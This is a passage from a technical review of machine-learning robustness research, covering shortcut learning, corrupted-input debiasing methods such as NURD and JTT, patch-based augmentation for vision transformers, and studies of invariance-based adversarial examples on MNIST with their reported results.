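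Most of this evidence comes from models the size of BERT or RoBERTa. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that few researchers have fine-tuned large language models on counterfactual data. Joshi and He's comparison of BERT and RoBERTa suggests that large language models could benefit less, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Resistance to attacks

Kaushik and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, Joshi and He, and Bae and colleagues used fixed test sets, so they don't report attack success rates. The closest evidence is that models trained on edits failed more often when the negation phrase was added, even though it doesn't change the label. An attacker could add that phrase to cause errors. Training on edits and training on ordinary data gave similar results on most of the other challenge sets that Huang and colleagues used, one of which contains spelling errors.

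*Enhancing Effectiveness and Robustness in a Low-Resource Regime via Decision-Boundary-aware Data Augmentation* (2024) uses a related method. It generates texts close to a classifier's decision boundary, where the classifier's answer would change, and gives them soft labels, which divide the probability between classes. Models trained on these texts resisted two word-substitution attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, better than models trained with other augmentation methods. The paper's explanation is that the models are less confident near the boundary. Counterfactually augmented data also puts training examples close to the boundary, but gives each one a definite label, so it might not reduce confidence as this method does.

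## Corrupted copies used to weaken shortcuts

Besides teaching models to reject scrambled input, researchers can use it to weaken shortcuts. If a corruption removes everything that should decide the label, a model that still predicts the label from what remains must be using shortcuts. Researchers can use that model's predictions, or the corrupted copies themselves, to steer a second model away from the same shortcuts. These experiments aim to improve accuracy on OOD data, so they test fairly directly whether learning from corrupted input improves generalisation.

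Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Nuisances via Negativa*, developed this idea for images and text. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows waterbirds mostly against water and landbirds mostly against land. The bird determines the label, but a model can use the background as a shortcut.

They first prove that training data alone cannot determine which cue a model should use. Suppose two cues, A and B, each match the label 90% of the time in training. In one possible world, A matches 90% of the time everywhere, while B's rate varies from place to place and is zero in some. In another, A and B swap roles. Both worlds produce the same training data. In the first world, following A is the only rule that beats guessing in every place, but in some places in the second world that rule is always wrong. A learning algorithm therefore needs outside information. For Waterbirds, this could be the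 knowledge that a bird's shape depends on how the parts of a picture fit together, while water is still recognisable in pieces.

### Removing the meaning and keeping the shortcut

The ideal corruption removes only the meaning. Puli and colleagues illustrate this with an input of three numbers of equal magnitude, one of which has its sign flipped, where the label is the position of the flipped number. The magnitude is a shortcut because it correlates with the label in training but not elsewhere. Shuffling the numbers removes all information about the flipped number's original position while leaving the magnitude unchanged.

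Real corruptions only approximate this. The image corruptions shuffled square pieces of the picture, blanked out its centre, removed the smooth, large-scale variation in brightness, or blanked out the brightest pixels. The NLI corruptions shuffled each sentence in chunks of one to four words, or deleted the premise, which leaves only the shortcuts in the hypothesis.

They combined these corruptions with four existing methods for avoiding shortcuts. One of the four, NURD, works like this on Waterbirds:

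1. Corrupt every training image, for example by shuffling its squares.
2. Train a first model, the biased model, to predict the bird from the corrupted image. It can use little except the background.
3. Give each intact image the weight p(y) / p(y | T(x)). Here p(y) is the share of training images with the correct label y, T(x) is the corrupted image, and p(y | T(x)) is the probability the biased model gives to y.
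4. Train the main model on the intact images, multiplying the loss on each one by its weight.

Suppose the training set has 100 birds of each kind, 90% of them on the matching background, and the biased model has learned to give 90% probability to the kind that matches the background. A matching image then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a mismatched one gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.

| Image | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
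| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird on water | 90 | 0.56 | 50 |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Landbird on land | 90 | 0.56 | 50 |
| Landbird on water | 10 | 5 | 50 |

After weighting, the background no longer predicts the label. Kaushik and colleagues' editors similarly broke the link between genre and opinion, but they had to write new reviews.

The other methods also train a biased model and give more influence to the examples it gets wrong. "Just train twice" (JTT) multiplies the loss on those examples by a constant. Debiased focal loss (DFL) is the focal loss described earlier, but uses the biased model's confidence in the correct label instead of the main model's. Product of experts (POE) multiplies the two models' probabilities before computing the loss, so the main model learns little from examples the biased model gets right.

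### Birds and X-rays

In the NURD experiment, 90% of the training birds were on the matching background, and the test set reversed this relationship. The JTT experiment used a version with 95% matching backgrounds and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

| What the biased model saw | NURD, accuracy | JTT, worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shuffled squares | 86.9 | 89.0 |
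| Centre blanked out | 86.9 | 88.2 |
| Large-scale variation removed | 83.5 | 87.2 |
| Brightest pixels blanked out | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| Random crop | 73.7 | 75.0 |
| Random noise | 82.0 | 71.0 |
| Intact image | under 70 | 86.5 |
| No biased model (standard training) | 68.0 | 72.0 |

These are large gains. With three of the four corruptions, NURD almost matched the 87.2% it reached when the researchers gave it the true background of every training image. NURD's low score with an intact image shows that the reweighting helps only when the bird is hidden from the biased model.

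Puli and colleagues also tested how much information about the bird remained after shuffling. They made a dataset in which the background did not predict the label and trained models on its shuffled images. Accuracy was 86% on intact images, 64% with squares 28 pixels wide and 58% with squares 14 pixels wide. Guessing would give 50% in each case. On the usual training data, models given images shuffled in squares of these sizes were right at least 85% of the time, so they must have relied mostly on the background.

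Random noise did surprisingly well with NURD. The paper's explanation is that the bird takes up little of the picture and water or land fills most of it, so noise hides the bird first. If so, noise helped because it was a crude version of the same corruption. Noise was much less reliable with JTT, where worst-group accuracy was zero at three of the four noise levels.

JTT worked nearly as well when its first model saw intact images, probably because that model relied mainly on the background and so got the mismatched birds wrong. The researchers also used validation images with labelled backgrounds to decide when to stop training it. The corruptions mattered more in a version of Waterbirds where the background predicted the label only 75% of the time. There, standard training scored 76.1% on the worst group, JTT with intact images 78.6%, and JTT with shuffled squares 84.6%.

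The approach also worked on chest X-rays, where the task was to recognise an enlarged heart and the shortcut was the hospital that took the X-ray. When the link between hospital and diagnosis was reversed at test time, standard training scored 65.3%. NURD scored 77.0% with shuffled squares, 78.7% with the centre blanked out and 69.0% with noise.

### HANS, ANLI and edited pairs

For text, Puli and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on HANS, ANLI and the SNLI pairs that editors had changed for Kaushik and colleagues. The table shows accuracy; the figures for HANS and the edited pairs are averages over four runs.

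| Test set | Standard training | POE, 3-word shuffles | DFL, 3-word shuffles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HANS | 63.6 | 66.7 | 68.4 |
| ANLI round 1 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 24.9 |
| ANLI round 2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| ANLI round 3 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 29.9 |
| SNLI, premise edited | 61.1 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| SNLI, hypothesis edited | 76.5 | 76.1 | 72.7 |

The HANS gains are modest but easier to interpret than the gain from Forced Invalidation. These models have no "invalid" output, so they can't raise their scores by rejecting unfamiliar sentences. Half of the HANS pairs are entailment, and standard models already get nearly all of those right, so the improvement must come from the pairs where shared words are misleading. When the researchers gave the biased model the actual HANS shortcuts instead of shuffled text, POE scored 66.3% and DFL 69.3%.

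Deleting the premise helped less, with scores of 64.5% for POE and 65.2% for DFL, probably because it also removes the word overlap between the two sentences, which shuffling preserves.

On ANLI, the gains were statistically significant for both methods in round 1 and for POE in round 2, but all the scores were still below the 33% that guessing would give. So weakening the overlap shortcut transferred only slightly to a dataset that wasn't built around it.

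JTT helped with another shortcut, the association between negation words and contradiction. Standard training averaged 82.4% accuracy but reached only 67.9% on the worst combination of label and negation. JTT raised the worst group to 71.3% with intact text, 72.1% without the premise and 74.3% with single-word shuffles. JTT therefore achieved about half of its largest gain without any corruption. Average accuracy fell to between 79% and 80% in all three cases, presumably because the negation shortcut is often right on MNLI.

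### Vision transformers and shuffled patches

The main model in those experiments trains only on intact inputs. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, showed the main model corrupted images. A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and processes them as a sequence. The researchers shuffled the patches, rotated each one separately, or covered the centre of the image with patches from its edges.

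A transformer that classified 84.1% of intact ImageNet photos correctly still got 57.8% right when the photos were cut into squares 32 pixels wide and the squares were shuffled. People can hardly recognise most of the shuffled photos, and guessing would give 0.1%. When the squares were 24 pixels wide and didn't line up with the model's own patches, its accuracy was 32.9%, compared with 9.2% for a similar network of an older, convolutional design.

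The researchers then trained transformers only on shuffled images and tested them on intact ones. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos was 79.1%, about five points lower than with normal training. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and other renditions of the same objects, it was 17 points lower, a drop of nearly half. Gupta and colleagues had similarly found that RoBERTa could learn MNLI almost as well from shuffled sentences as from intact ones. The image experiment adds evidence that the cues left after shuffling are the ones that fail on new data.

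To discourage a model from using those cues, Qin and colleagues added a second term to the ordinary loss:

L = L₀ + λ · L_neg.

The experiments used three versions of L_neg. The uniform version trains the model to give every class the same probability on a corrupted image. The distance version pushes the model's predicted probabilities for the corrupted image away from those for the original. The contrastive version pulls the internal representations of images of the same class together and pushes those of corrupted copies away.

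ImageNet-A contains natural photos that models tend to misclassify, and ImageNet-C contains photos with noise, blur, simulated weather and similar damage. In the table, "varied images" means the model also trained on copies made with RandAugment, which alters a photo without changing its label.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 77.6 | 6.7 | 50.8 | 20.3 |
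| With rotated patches, uniform loss | 78.2 | 7.0 | 52.4 | 21.4 |
| Varied images | 79.1 | 7.2 | 55.2 | 23.0 |
| With rotated patches, distance loss | 79.1 | 7.9 | 56.7 | 23.8 |
| Varied images, larger pre-training set | 84.4 | 28.7 | 67.2 | 38.7 |
| With shuffled patches, distance loss | 84.5 | 29.7 | 68.0 | 39.6 |

The gains are small, usually about one point, but they appear in most settings and don't reduce accuracy on ordinary photos. Scores in the last row varied by at most 0.3 points over four runs, so the gains there are unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest gains are on ImageNet-A when the baseline is weak. A lower-resolution variant of the standard model, with patches 32 pixels wide, scored 3.7% on ImageNet-A both before and after training with the uniform loss.

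The contrastive loss had the best overall results, but most of its benefit came from the ordinary contrastive term rather than from corrupted images. Adding that term to standard training raised ImageNet-R accuracy from 20.3% to 22.8%, and also including rotated patches raised it to 23.6%.

ImageNet-A is the closest of these tests to an attack, but it is a fixed set of photos. Neither Puli and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues measured attack success rates.

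### Sensitivity only to useful features

Shuffling a whole image treats every surviving cue as suspect. Kim, Glasner and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Robustness and Sensitivity using Feature Contrastive Learning*, instead decided separately for each input which features the model should react to. For feature j of an input x, such as one pixel, they define

utility = |∂ℓ/∂xⱼ| and sensitivity = ‖∂φ/∂xⱼ‖,

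where ℓ is the loss and φ(x) is the model's internal representation of x. Utility measures how much a small change to the feature affects the loss, and sensitivity measures how much it affects the representation. For text, they delete a word and measure the two changes directly.

After some ordinary training, the method makes two copies of the input and adds noise to the highest-utility features in one and the lowest-utility features in the other. A contrastive loss then trains sensitivity to the first change by pushing that copy's representation away from the original's, and invariance to the second by pulling that copy's representation towards it.

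In one test, the researchers added a small digit to the corner of images of handwritten digits. The small digit changed the correct label if the central digit was 0 to 4, but not if it was 5 to 9. On clean images, the method scored 92.1%, about the same as standard training (92.5%). When 15% of the pixels were replaced by random greys, a kind of noise absent from the training images, the method scored 63.8%, compared with 41.2% for standard training.

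On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, similar noise reduced the accuracy of a model with standard training to 13.2%. Training on noisy copies raised this to 34.1%, and Kim and colleagues' method raised it to 37.5%, but the difference between the two was smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10-C, which has 19 kinds of damage, the method clearly helped against noise but hardly at all against blur or weather. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose only from 34.1% to 34.4%. These results are stronger evidence that the method protects against noise than that it improves OOD generalisation in general.

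The abstract reports better generalisation under noise on both image and text data, but the text experiment, on SST-2, has no noise. Both training methods reached 87.5% accuracy. The new method raised the correlation between the model's sensitivity to each word and human ratings of how strongly that word expresses sentiment from 0.67 to 0.76. In "A well-made and often lovely depiction of the mysteries of friendship", the standard model was more sensitive to "often" and "friendship" than to "lovely", and not at all sensitive to "well-made". The new model was most sensitive to "lovely" and "well-made".

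The method also has no clear way to tell a useful feature from a shortcut. It calculates utility from the model's own loss, so a background that helps the model classify training images counts as useful. The method would then make the model more sensitive to that background. Kim and colleagues don't aim for adversarial robustness, and they point out that a model should change its answer when someone alters a feature that matters.

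### Detecting the corruption or dropping the shortcut

As with scrambled text, a model trained on shuffled images might only learn to detect the shuffling, perhaps from the straight seams between squares, or it might learn to rely less on texture and colour, which shuffling preserves. Either would lower its accuracy on shuffled images, but only the second would change how it classifies intact ones.

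Qin and colleagues report that their trained models' accuracy on corrupted images fell almost to chance, which fits either explanation. Their test of texture bias is more informative. It uses intact-looking images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. A standard transformer chose texture for 71.7% of the images it classified by either shape or texture. Training with rotated patches lowered this to 66.5%, so most of the reliance on texture remained.

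Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021) provide stronger evidence in *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*. They trained networks, without using labels, to represent two versions of the same photo similarly and a collage of patches from that photo differently. They worried that the network would just look for the lines between patches, so they varied the patch size. They also measured how similar the network's representation of a photo was to that of a smooth synthetic image with the same texture. The synthetic images have no patch lines, and the training hadn't used them, but average similarity still fell from 0.41 to 0.35, and to 0.19 with a stronger penalty. A network that had only learned to find lines would not have shown this drop.

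The same training improved accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet from 77.9% to 79.4%, and on sketches of the same classes from 28.2% to 31.8%. On the full ImageNet, the gain on sketches was about one percentage point.

These results help explain why Sinha and colleagues saw almost no change on ANLI after training RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled text. Their model could meet that goal just by detecting the shuffling. Training with an "invalid" label explicitly teaches a model to detect corruption. In the reweighting experiments, the main model never receives a corrupted input, so training can only change how it handles intact examples.

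The stage of training may also matter. Sinha and colleagues applied their loss while fine-tuning an already pre-trained model. When Qin and colleagues used shuffled patches and the very similar uniform loss only in fine-tuning, accuracy stayed at 23.0% on ImageNet-R and rose by 0.1 points on ImageNet-C. Using them only in pre-training raised accuracy to 23.5% on ImageNet-R and by one point on ImageNet-C. The distance loss did help in fine-tuning when the model had a larger pre-training set, so the stage of training is only a possible explanation for the weak text results.

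The tests also differ. Waterbirds reverses the shortcut that the corruption preserves, so a method that removes this shortcut should do well there. On ANLI, the reweighting methods gained less than two points, which is close to Sinha and colleagues' null result.

Better OOD accuracy doesn't prove that a model has dropped the shortcut that training was meant to remove. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) examines methods that train a model to answer questions about a picture by making it more sensitive to the regions that people marked as relevant. Accuracy on a shifted test set also improved when the researchers chose the regions at random, even if they chose new ones on every pass through the data. Some of the benefit seems to come from making training harder in any way. Puli and colleagues' comparisons with noise and cropping help rule out this explanation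 for images, but they have no such comparison for text. Focal loss alone also improves HANS scores, so part of the gain on HANS may not be specific to the corrupted copies.

Recent work on models that reason about images uses a similar loss. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) hid much of each training image, for example 60% of its patches, and rewarded the model when this made its answer less probable. In four comparisons, average scores on visual reasoning tests rose by a relative 4.4% to 5.5%. In a fifth, they rose by 17.5%, but the baseline's training had collapsed. These tests don't isolate a shortcut, so the gains are stronger evidence of better image use than of better OOD generalisation.

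That work also shows a weakness of losses that reward any difference between two outputs. The difference has no upper limit, so a model can keep increasing it by producing strange outputs on masked images, and training can collapse. The researchers added terms to the loss to keep the model's outputs from becoming too random. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) raises the same objection to training a language model to differ as much as possible from one that takes shortcuts. *CPPO* (2026) applies a similar loss only to the words of an answer that depend on the image.

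### When the wrong information survives

This depends on the corruption removing the meaning and leaving the shortcut. If it removes both, the biased model can only guess, every example gets about the same weight, and NURD becomes standard training. Suppose dogs often appear beside cows in a set of farm photos. Shuffling the squares would break up the dog as well as the cow, so the biased model couldn't learn to rely on the dog. Puli and colleagues built a similar case with digits surrounded by coloured squares, where the position of each colour helped to predict the label. Shuffling would have destroyed that shortcut, so they blanked out the digit instead. Accuracy rose from 51.7% with standard training to 71.1%.

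The opposite error, leaving some of the meaning in the corrupted copy, is more harmful, because the biased model uses that meaning and the main model learns to discount information it needs. For example, texture is a shortcut for telling a dog from a car, but it partly defines a dog's breed. When Ge and colleagues strengthened their penalty, accuracy on sketches rose further, to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary photos fell to 75.6%. The network still recognised dogs as dogs 97.7% of the time, but its accuracy on breeds fell from 72.9% to 67.6%.

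For some tasks, the model should use the features that survive shuffling. *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) trains detectors of AI-generated images on images whose patches are shuffled but whose labels stay correct, because small local flaws reveal that an image is generated and the scene is a distraction. This helped CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions, but other networks became less accurate or failed to learn.

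Choosing a corruption therefore takes some knowledge of the shortcut, even if the method doesn't need the shortcut labelled in the training data. When bright pixels in X-rays were blanked out, NURD scored between 57.1% and 71.0% depending on the threshold, compared with 65.3% for standard training. Puli and colleagues chose such settings using validation data that already countered the shortcut, including 1,000 HANS examples for POE and DFL. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) similarly notes that such methods depend on how well the assumed bias matches what the main model tends to learn.

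This is harder with text because shuffling a sentence keeps all its words. A model can still detect that the premise contains "two" and the hypothesis contains "three", which is often enough to choose the right label. A biased model trained on shuffled text will use such differences, and DFL will then give less weight to the examples from which the main model could learn to use them. This could explain why DFL with 3-word shuffles improved on HANS but lost about three points on Kaushik and colleagues' edited pairs, where a small change of wording often decides the label. With the premise deleted, the biased model couldn't compare the two sentences, and DFL averaged 69.3% on the edited pairs, compared with 68.8% for standard training.

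## Image classifiers made robust until they ignore real changes

Training on shuffled patches aims to make an image classifier react more to changes. Most research on robust image classifiers aims for the opposite, training a model to keep its answer when an attacker alters the pixels slightly. In this invariance training, researchers can set exactly how large a change to an image the model should ignore, so images are well suited to testing whether reducing oversensitivity causes undersensitivity.

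### Different objects, identical outputs

Networks with ordinary training already ignore much of what is in an image. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this with an invertible network, whose exact input can be recovered from its output. The output has as many numbers as the input image. The label depends only on a few of them, one per class (zₛ), and not on the rest (zₙ). The attack has three steps.

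1. Run the network on photos of two different objects.
2. Combine zₛ from one photo with zₙ from the other.
3. Run the network backwards to find the image that produces this combination.

The resulting image looks like the photo that supplied zₙ, but the network gives it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the photo that supplied zₛ. The network was about as accurate as a standard one, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% against 30.4% for ResNet-18. Jacobsen and colleagues got nearly the same result on an ordinary, non-invertible ResNet by adjusting the pixels step by step.

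They blame cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Minimising it trains zₛ to predict the label, but doesn't require the network to use all the evidence in the image. The unused part of the output, zₙ, identified the digit just as well on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A separate classifier given only zₙ misclassified 0.34% of test images, compared with 0.39% for zₛ.

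Their remedy, independence cross-entropy, adds an opponent that tries to read the label from zₙ:

min over the network, max over the opponent: CE(zₛ) − CE(zₙ),

where CE is the cross-entropy loss of a prediction made from that part of the output. The network learns to predict the label from zₛ while hiding it from the opponent. A further term helps to keep the two parts independent.

Jacobsen and colleagues tested this on two versions of MNIST, each with an added shortcut. In the first, the position of a single pixel indicated the digit in the training images, but the pixel was absent from the test images. In the second, each digit had its own type of background texture in training, but the test images paired digits and textures at random. The table shows error rates on the test images.

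| Network and loss | Pixel code removed | Textures randomised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

When the network is kept the same, the new loss produces large gains of 22 and 14 points without raising error on ordinary MNIST. The paper's headline figure of up to 38 points comes from a comparison with a different network. The gains support the idea that undersensitivity and poor OOD generalisation can share a cause, at least when the shortcut is artificial and very strong.

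The new loss did not fully remove information about the label from zₙ. After training with it, a separate classifier that saw only zₙ still identified 72% of digits, where guessing would give about 10%. The paper's proof that the new loss protects against such shifts assumes that zₙ contains no information about the label. Jacobsen and colleagues didn't test whether the new loss made the network easier or harder to fool with small changes to the pixels.

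A toy example in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows how ignoring part of the input can cause both faults. Each point has 500 coordinates and lies on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.3. The classifier predicts which sphere a point is on from only the first 490 coordinates. It is almost always right on random points, because the other ten usually contribute little to the distance from the centre.

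The classifier is oversensitive because an attacker can change its answer by shifting some of an outer-sphere point's length into the ten unmeasured coordinates, even though the point stays on the outer sphere. It is also undersensitive because an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only the unmeasured coordinates, and the classifier keeps its answer. Measuring all 500 coordinates would fix both faults, so in this example reducing one doesn't make the other worse.

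### No single safe radius

The trade-off comes from how image researchers usually decide which changes a model should ignore. They pick a measure of distance and a radius ε, and train the model to give the same answer for every image within ε of a training image. The common measures are ℓ0, the number of pixels that differ; ℓ2, the square root of the summed squared differences; and ℓ∞, the largest difference in any one pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

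Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle O if it always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Formally, whenever O(x) = O(x₁) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

If this fails anywhere, the distance is misaligned. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different valid label, and let x₂ be the image that this change produces. If the distance is misaligned at x, some x₁ has the same label as x but lies further away than x₂. There are then two options:

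- With ε at or below ε\*(x), the training doesn't cover x₁, so the model may get it wrong. That would be oversensitivity.
- With ε above ε\*(x), the training covers x₂, so a model that learns what it is taught will give x₂ the label of x. That is undersensitivity.

In an example from Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper, replacing the tennis ball in a photo with a strawberry changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 23.2, while a nearly invisible disturbance of the whole photo changes it by 24.3. A classifier that ignores every change up to the size of the disturbance therefore also ignores the strawberry.

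Too large a radius forces an error, whereas with too small a radius, a model could still classify x₁ correctly for some other reason, such as more varied training data.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance, which would avoid this problem, is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, you could classify every image correctly by keeping one example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Conversely, with a perfect classifier, you could define an aligned distance as 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

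The proof depends on a strict definition of an aligned distance, under which every 8 must be closer to a given 8 than any image of another digit is, however different the two 8s look. A defence only needs a distance that separates the harmless edits an attacker might make from the edits that change the label. The lemma rules out a perfect distance, but a better one than ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ could still reduce the conflict.

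### Turning one digit into another

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether robust models make this mistake by editing images slightly so that a person sees a different digit. They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to resist fairly large changes. For the ℓ0 attack, they started with a test image, such as an 8, and followed these steps.

1. Take the training images of all other digits, and rotate, shift, slant and resize them slightly in many ways.
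2. Find the resulting image that is closest to the 8. Suppose it is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half of the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
4. Apply every possible combination of clusters to the 8, and use a generative model to pick the result that looks most like a genuine digit of the new class.

The last step halves the number of altered pixels, since turning an 8 into a 3 may only require erasing part of its left side. Successful attacks changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The simpler ℓ∞ attack blends the original towards an aligned image of another digit, without changing any pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also made 50 edits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

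None of these attacks uses the model. Whether an edit succeeds depends only on how people label the digit, so Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 raters to label 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The raters were nearly unanimous on the unaltered digits. The table shows how often the ℓ∞ edits changed the label people gave.

| Largest change to a pixel | Automatic edits | Edits by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
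| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The ℓ0 attack changed the label of 55 images out of 100. The paper reports that at least 70% of raters agreed on each new label, but it also reports 34 images with agreement on the old label and 18 with no agreement, which brings the total to 107. The 2019 version gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. The 55 probably counts the images whose most common answer changed, which is also the criterion the researchers used to choose images for testing models.

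### Robust models agree less with people

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six models, five of them with defences, on the successful edits. One defence, PGD training, is a common form of adversarial training in which the attacker repeatedly nudges the pixels to increase the model's loss. ABS and Binary-ABS classify a digit by modelling how each class of digit looks, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white. ℓ0 Sparse filters the image to remove changes to a few pixels.

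The "resists" columns give accuracy under standard attacks, which are meant to preserve the label. The "agrees" columns show how often the model gave the same new label as people after a successful edit. The ℓ∞ figures are for changes of up to 0.3.

| Model | Resists ℓ0 | Agrees, ℓ0 edits | Resists ℓ∞ | Agrees, ℓ∞ edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% |
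| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% |
| PGD training, ℓ∞ | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% |
| PGD training, ℓ2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% |

Every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended one. The pattern is clearest for ℓ∞ changes, where the two models that resisted standard attacks recognised none of the changed digits, although there were only 21. This can happen in Binary-ABS because it rounds each pixel to black or white, which removes most small disturbances but also removes a visible grey stroke that turns a 1 into a 4.

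The ℓ0 results show the trade-off less clearly. Binary-ABS resisted standard ℓ0 attacks best but wasn't the worst at recognising changed digits, and the ℓ∞ PGD model agreed with human labels less often than the undefended model without gaining any ℓ0 resistance. The comparison also depends on which undefended model is used. In the 2019 version, Jacobsen and colleagues reported only 54% agreement on ℓ0 edits for their baseline, and ABS and the ℓ∞ PGD model did no worse. The 80% in the later paper comes from a ResNet-18, which has a different design from the defended models.

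Tramèr and colleagues answered most of this objection with a more controlled experiment, in which they trained one network design repeatedly with PGD and changed only the radius. Models trained with larger radii resisted standard attacks better but matched people's labels less often on the edited digits. Even models trained with a radius below 0.1 did worse on the edits than an undefended model. The models were also undersensitive to changes larger than those they were protected against. A model trained with a radius of 0.3 was right on 92% of images under standard attacks of that size, but on only 7% when the size rose to 0.4. But training with a radius of 0.2 was enough to make a model worse on label-changing edits of 0.3 and above.

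The most striking case is a model whose developers had proved that, for at least 87% of MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could change its prediction from the correct label. On the 100 automatic edits of that size, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the edits made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

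These two figures nearly match the shares of edits that left people's labels unchanged, 63% and 12%. The model was therefore right on nearly all the digits that people still labelled the same way and wrong on nearly all the rest. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, and edits within this radius often change the right answer.

### Why the test set hides the problem

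Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can ignore such large changes and still do well on the ordinary test set because it relies on overly robust features, which are shortcuts that survive changes large enough to alter the true label. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and changes of 0.4 per pixel don't destroy this cue. The cue would be of little help across all the ways a person could draw digits.

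They describe the idea with a small artificial task. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let k be a number above 1:

x₁ = z/2,

x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise,

x₃, …, x\_{d+2} drawn from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

The true label is the sign of x₁. Setting k = 100 represents the world at large, where x₂ matches the label only 50.5% of the time and is nearly useless for predicting it. But datasets leave out unusual cases. For example, MNIST's digits are all centred and upright. Tramèr and colleagues represent this omission by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the label 95.5% of the time.

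A model trained to withstand changes of up to 0.99 in every feature can't rely on x₁, because the attacker can push it from 0.5 to −0.49. The attacker can only push x₂ from 1 to 0.01, which doesn't change its sign. So a model that answers with the sign of x₂ is right about 95% of the time on the cleaned data, even under attack (ignoring a little label noise that the paper adds). But pushing x₁ to −0.49 changes the true label, and the model's answer stays the same. A test set cleaned in the same way can't reveal this error.

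Tramèr and colleagues also claim that the most accurate classifier on the cleaned data would fail after tiny changes to x₃ and later features. That doesn't seem to hold in the task as they define it, because x₁ contains all the available information about the label and the best classifier can ignore everything else. It could hold in a variant they mention, where x₁ is hard to learn. The result about x₂ doesn't depend on this claim.

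If spurious features cause the problem, varying them in training should help. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits before adding the ℓ∞ attack. This made robustness at large radii harder to achieve, as expected when the attack changes the correct label of some images. The resulting models agreed with people more often on edited digits, but those trained with large radii still did worse than an undefended model.

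### Adding label-changing edits to training

All of these experiments increase invariance and then measure undersensitivity, so they don't test the converse claim that training for sensitivity causes oversensitivity. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing this by training on the edited digits.

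Ten people labelled 500 edited images generated with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm. The table gives accuracy on ordinary MNIST images, on 100 images under a standard ℓ∞ attack of size 0.3, and on 100 images edited by hand to change their correct label.

| Training | Ordinary images | Standard attack | Label-changing edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary, then label-changing edits | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
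| Standard attacks | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Standard attacks, then label-changing edits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

One model was trained on standard attacks, then on digits edited to change their correct label. The second stage raised accuracy on such edits by 9 points but cut resistance to standard attacks by 37 points. Of the image results, this comes closest to showing that sensitivity training causes oversensitivity. But the second stage included no standard attacks, so the model may have lost resistance simply because that training stopped. Further training on unedited digits would have been a useful control for this.

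Training on both kinds together lowered resistance by 10 points and raised the score on label-changing edits by 13. Rauter and colleagues calculate that this model is the best choice if between 43% and 90% of the attacks it faces change the label. At one point during training it reached 87% and 76% on these two measures, which would be almost no trade-off. But they picked that point afterwards from an unstable run, and with 100 images per test, differences of a few points mean little.

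When Rauter and colleagues used the algorithm's labels instead of people's, the ordinary model's accuracy on unedited digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. The algorithm cannot detect which of its edits changed the digit people see. Tramèr and colleagues' raters saw a new digit in some of the automatic edits and the old one in others, so any label assigned by rule will often be wrong.

### Photos and smaller changes

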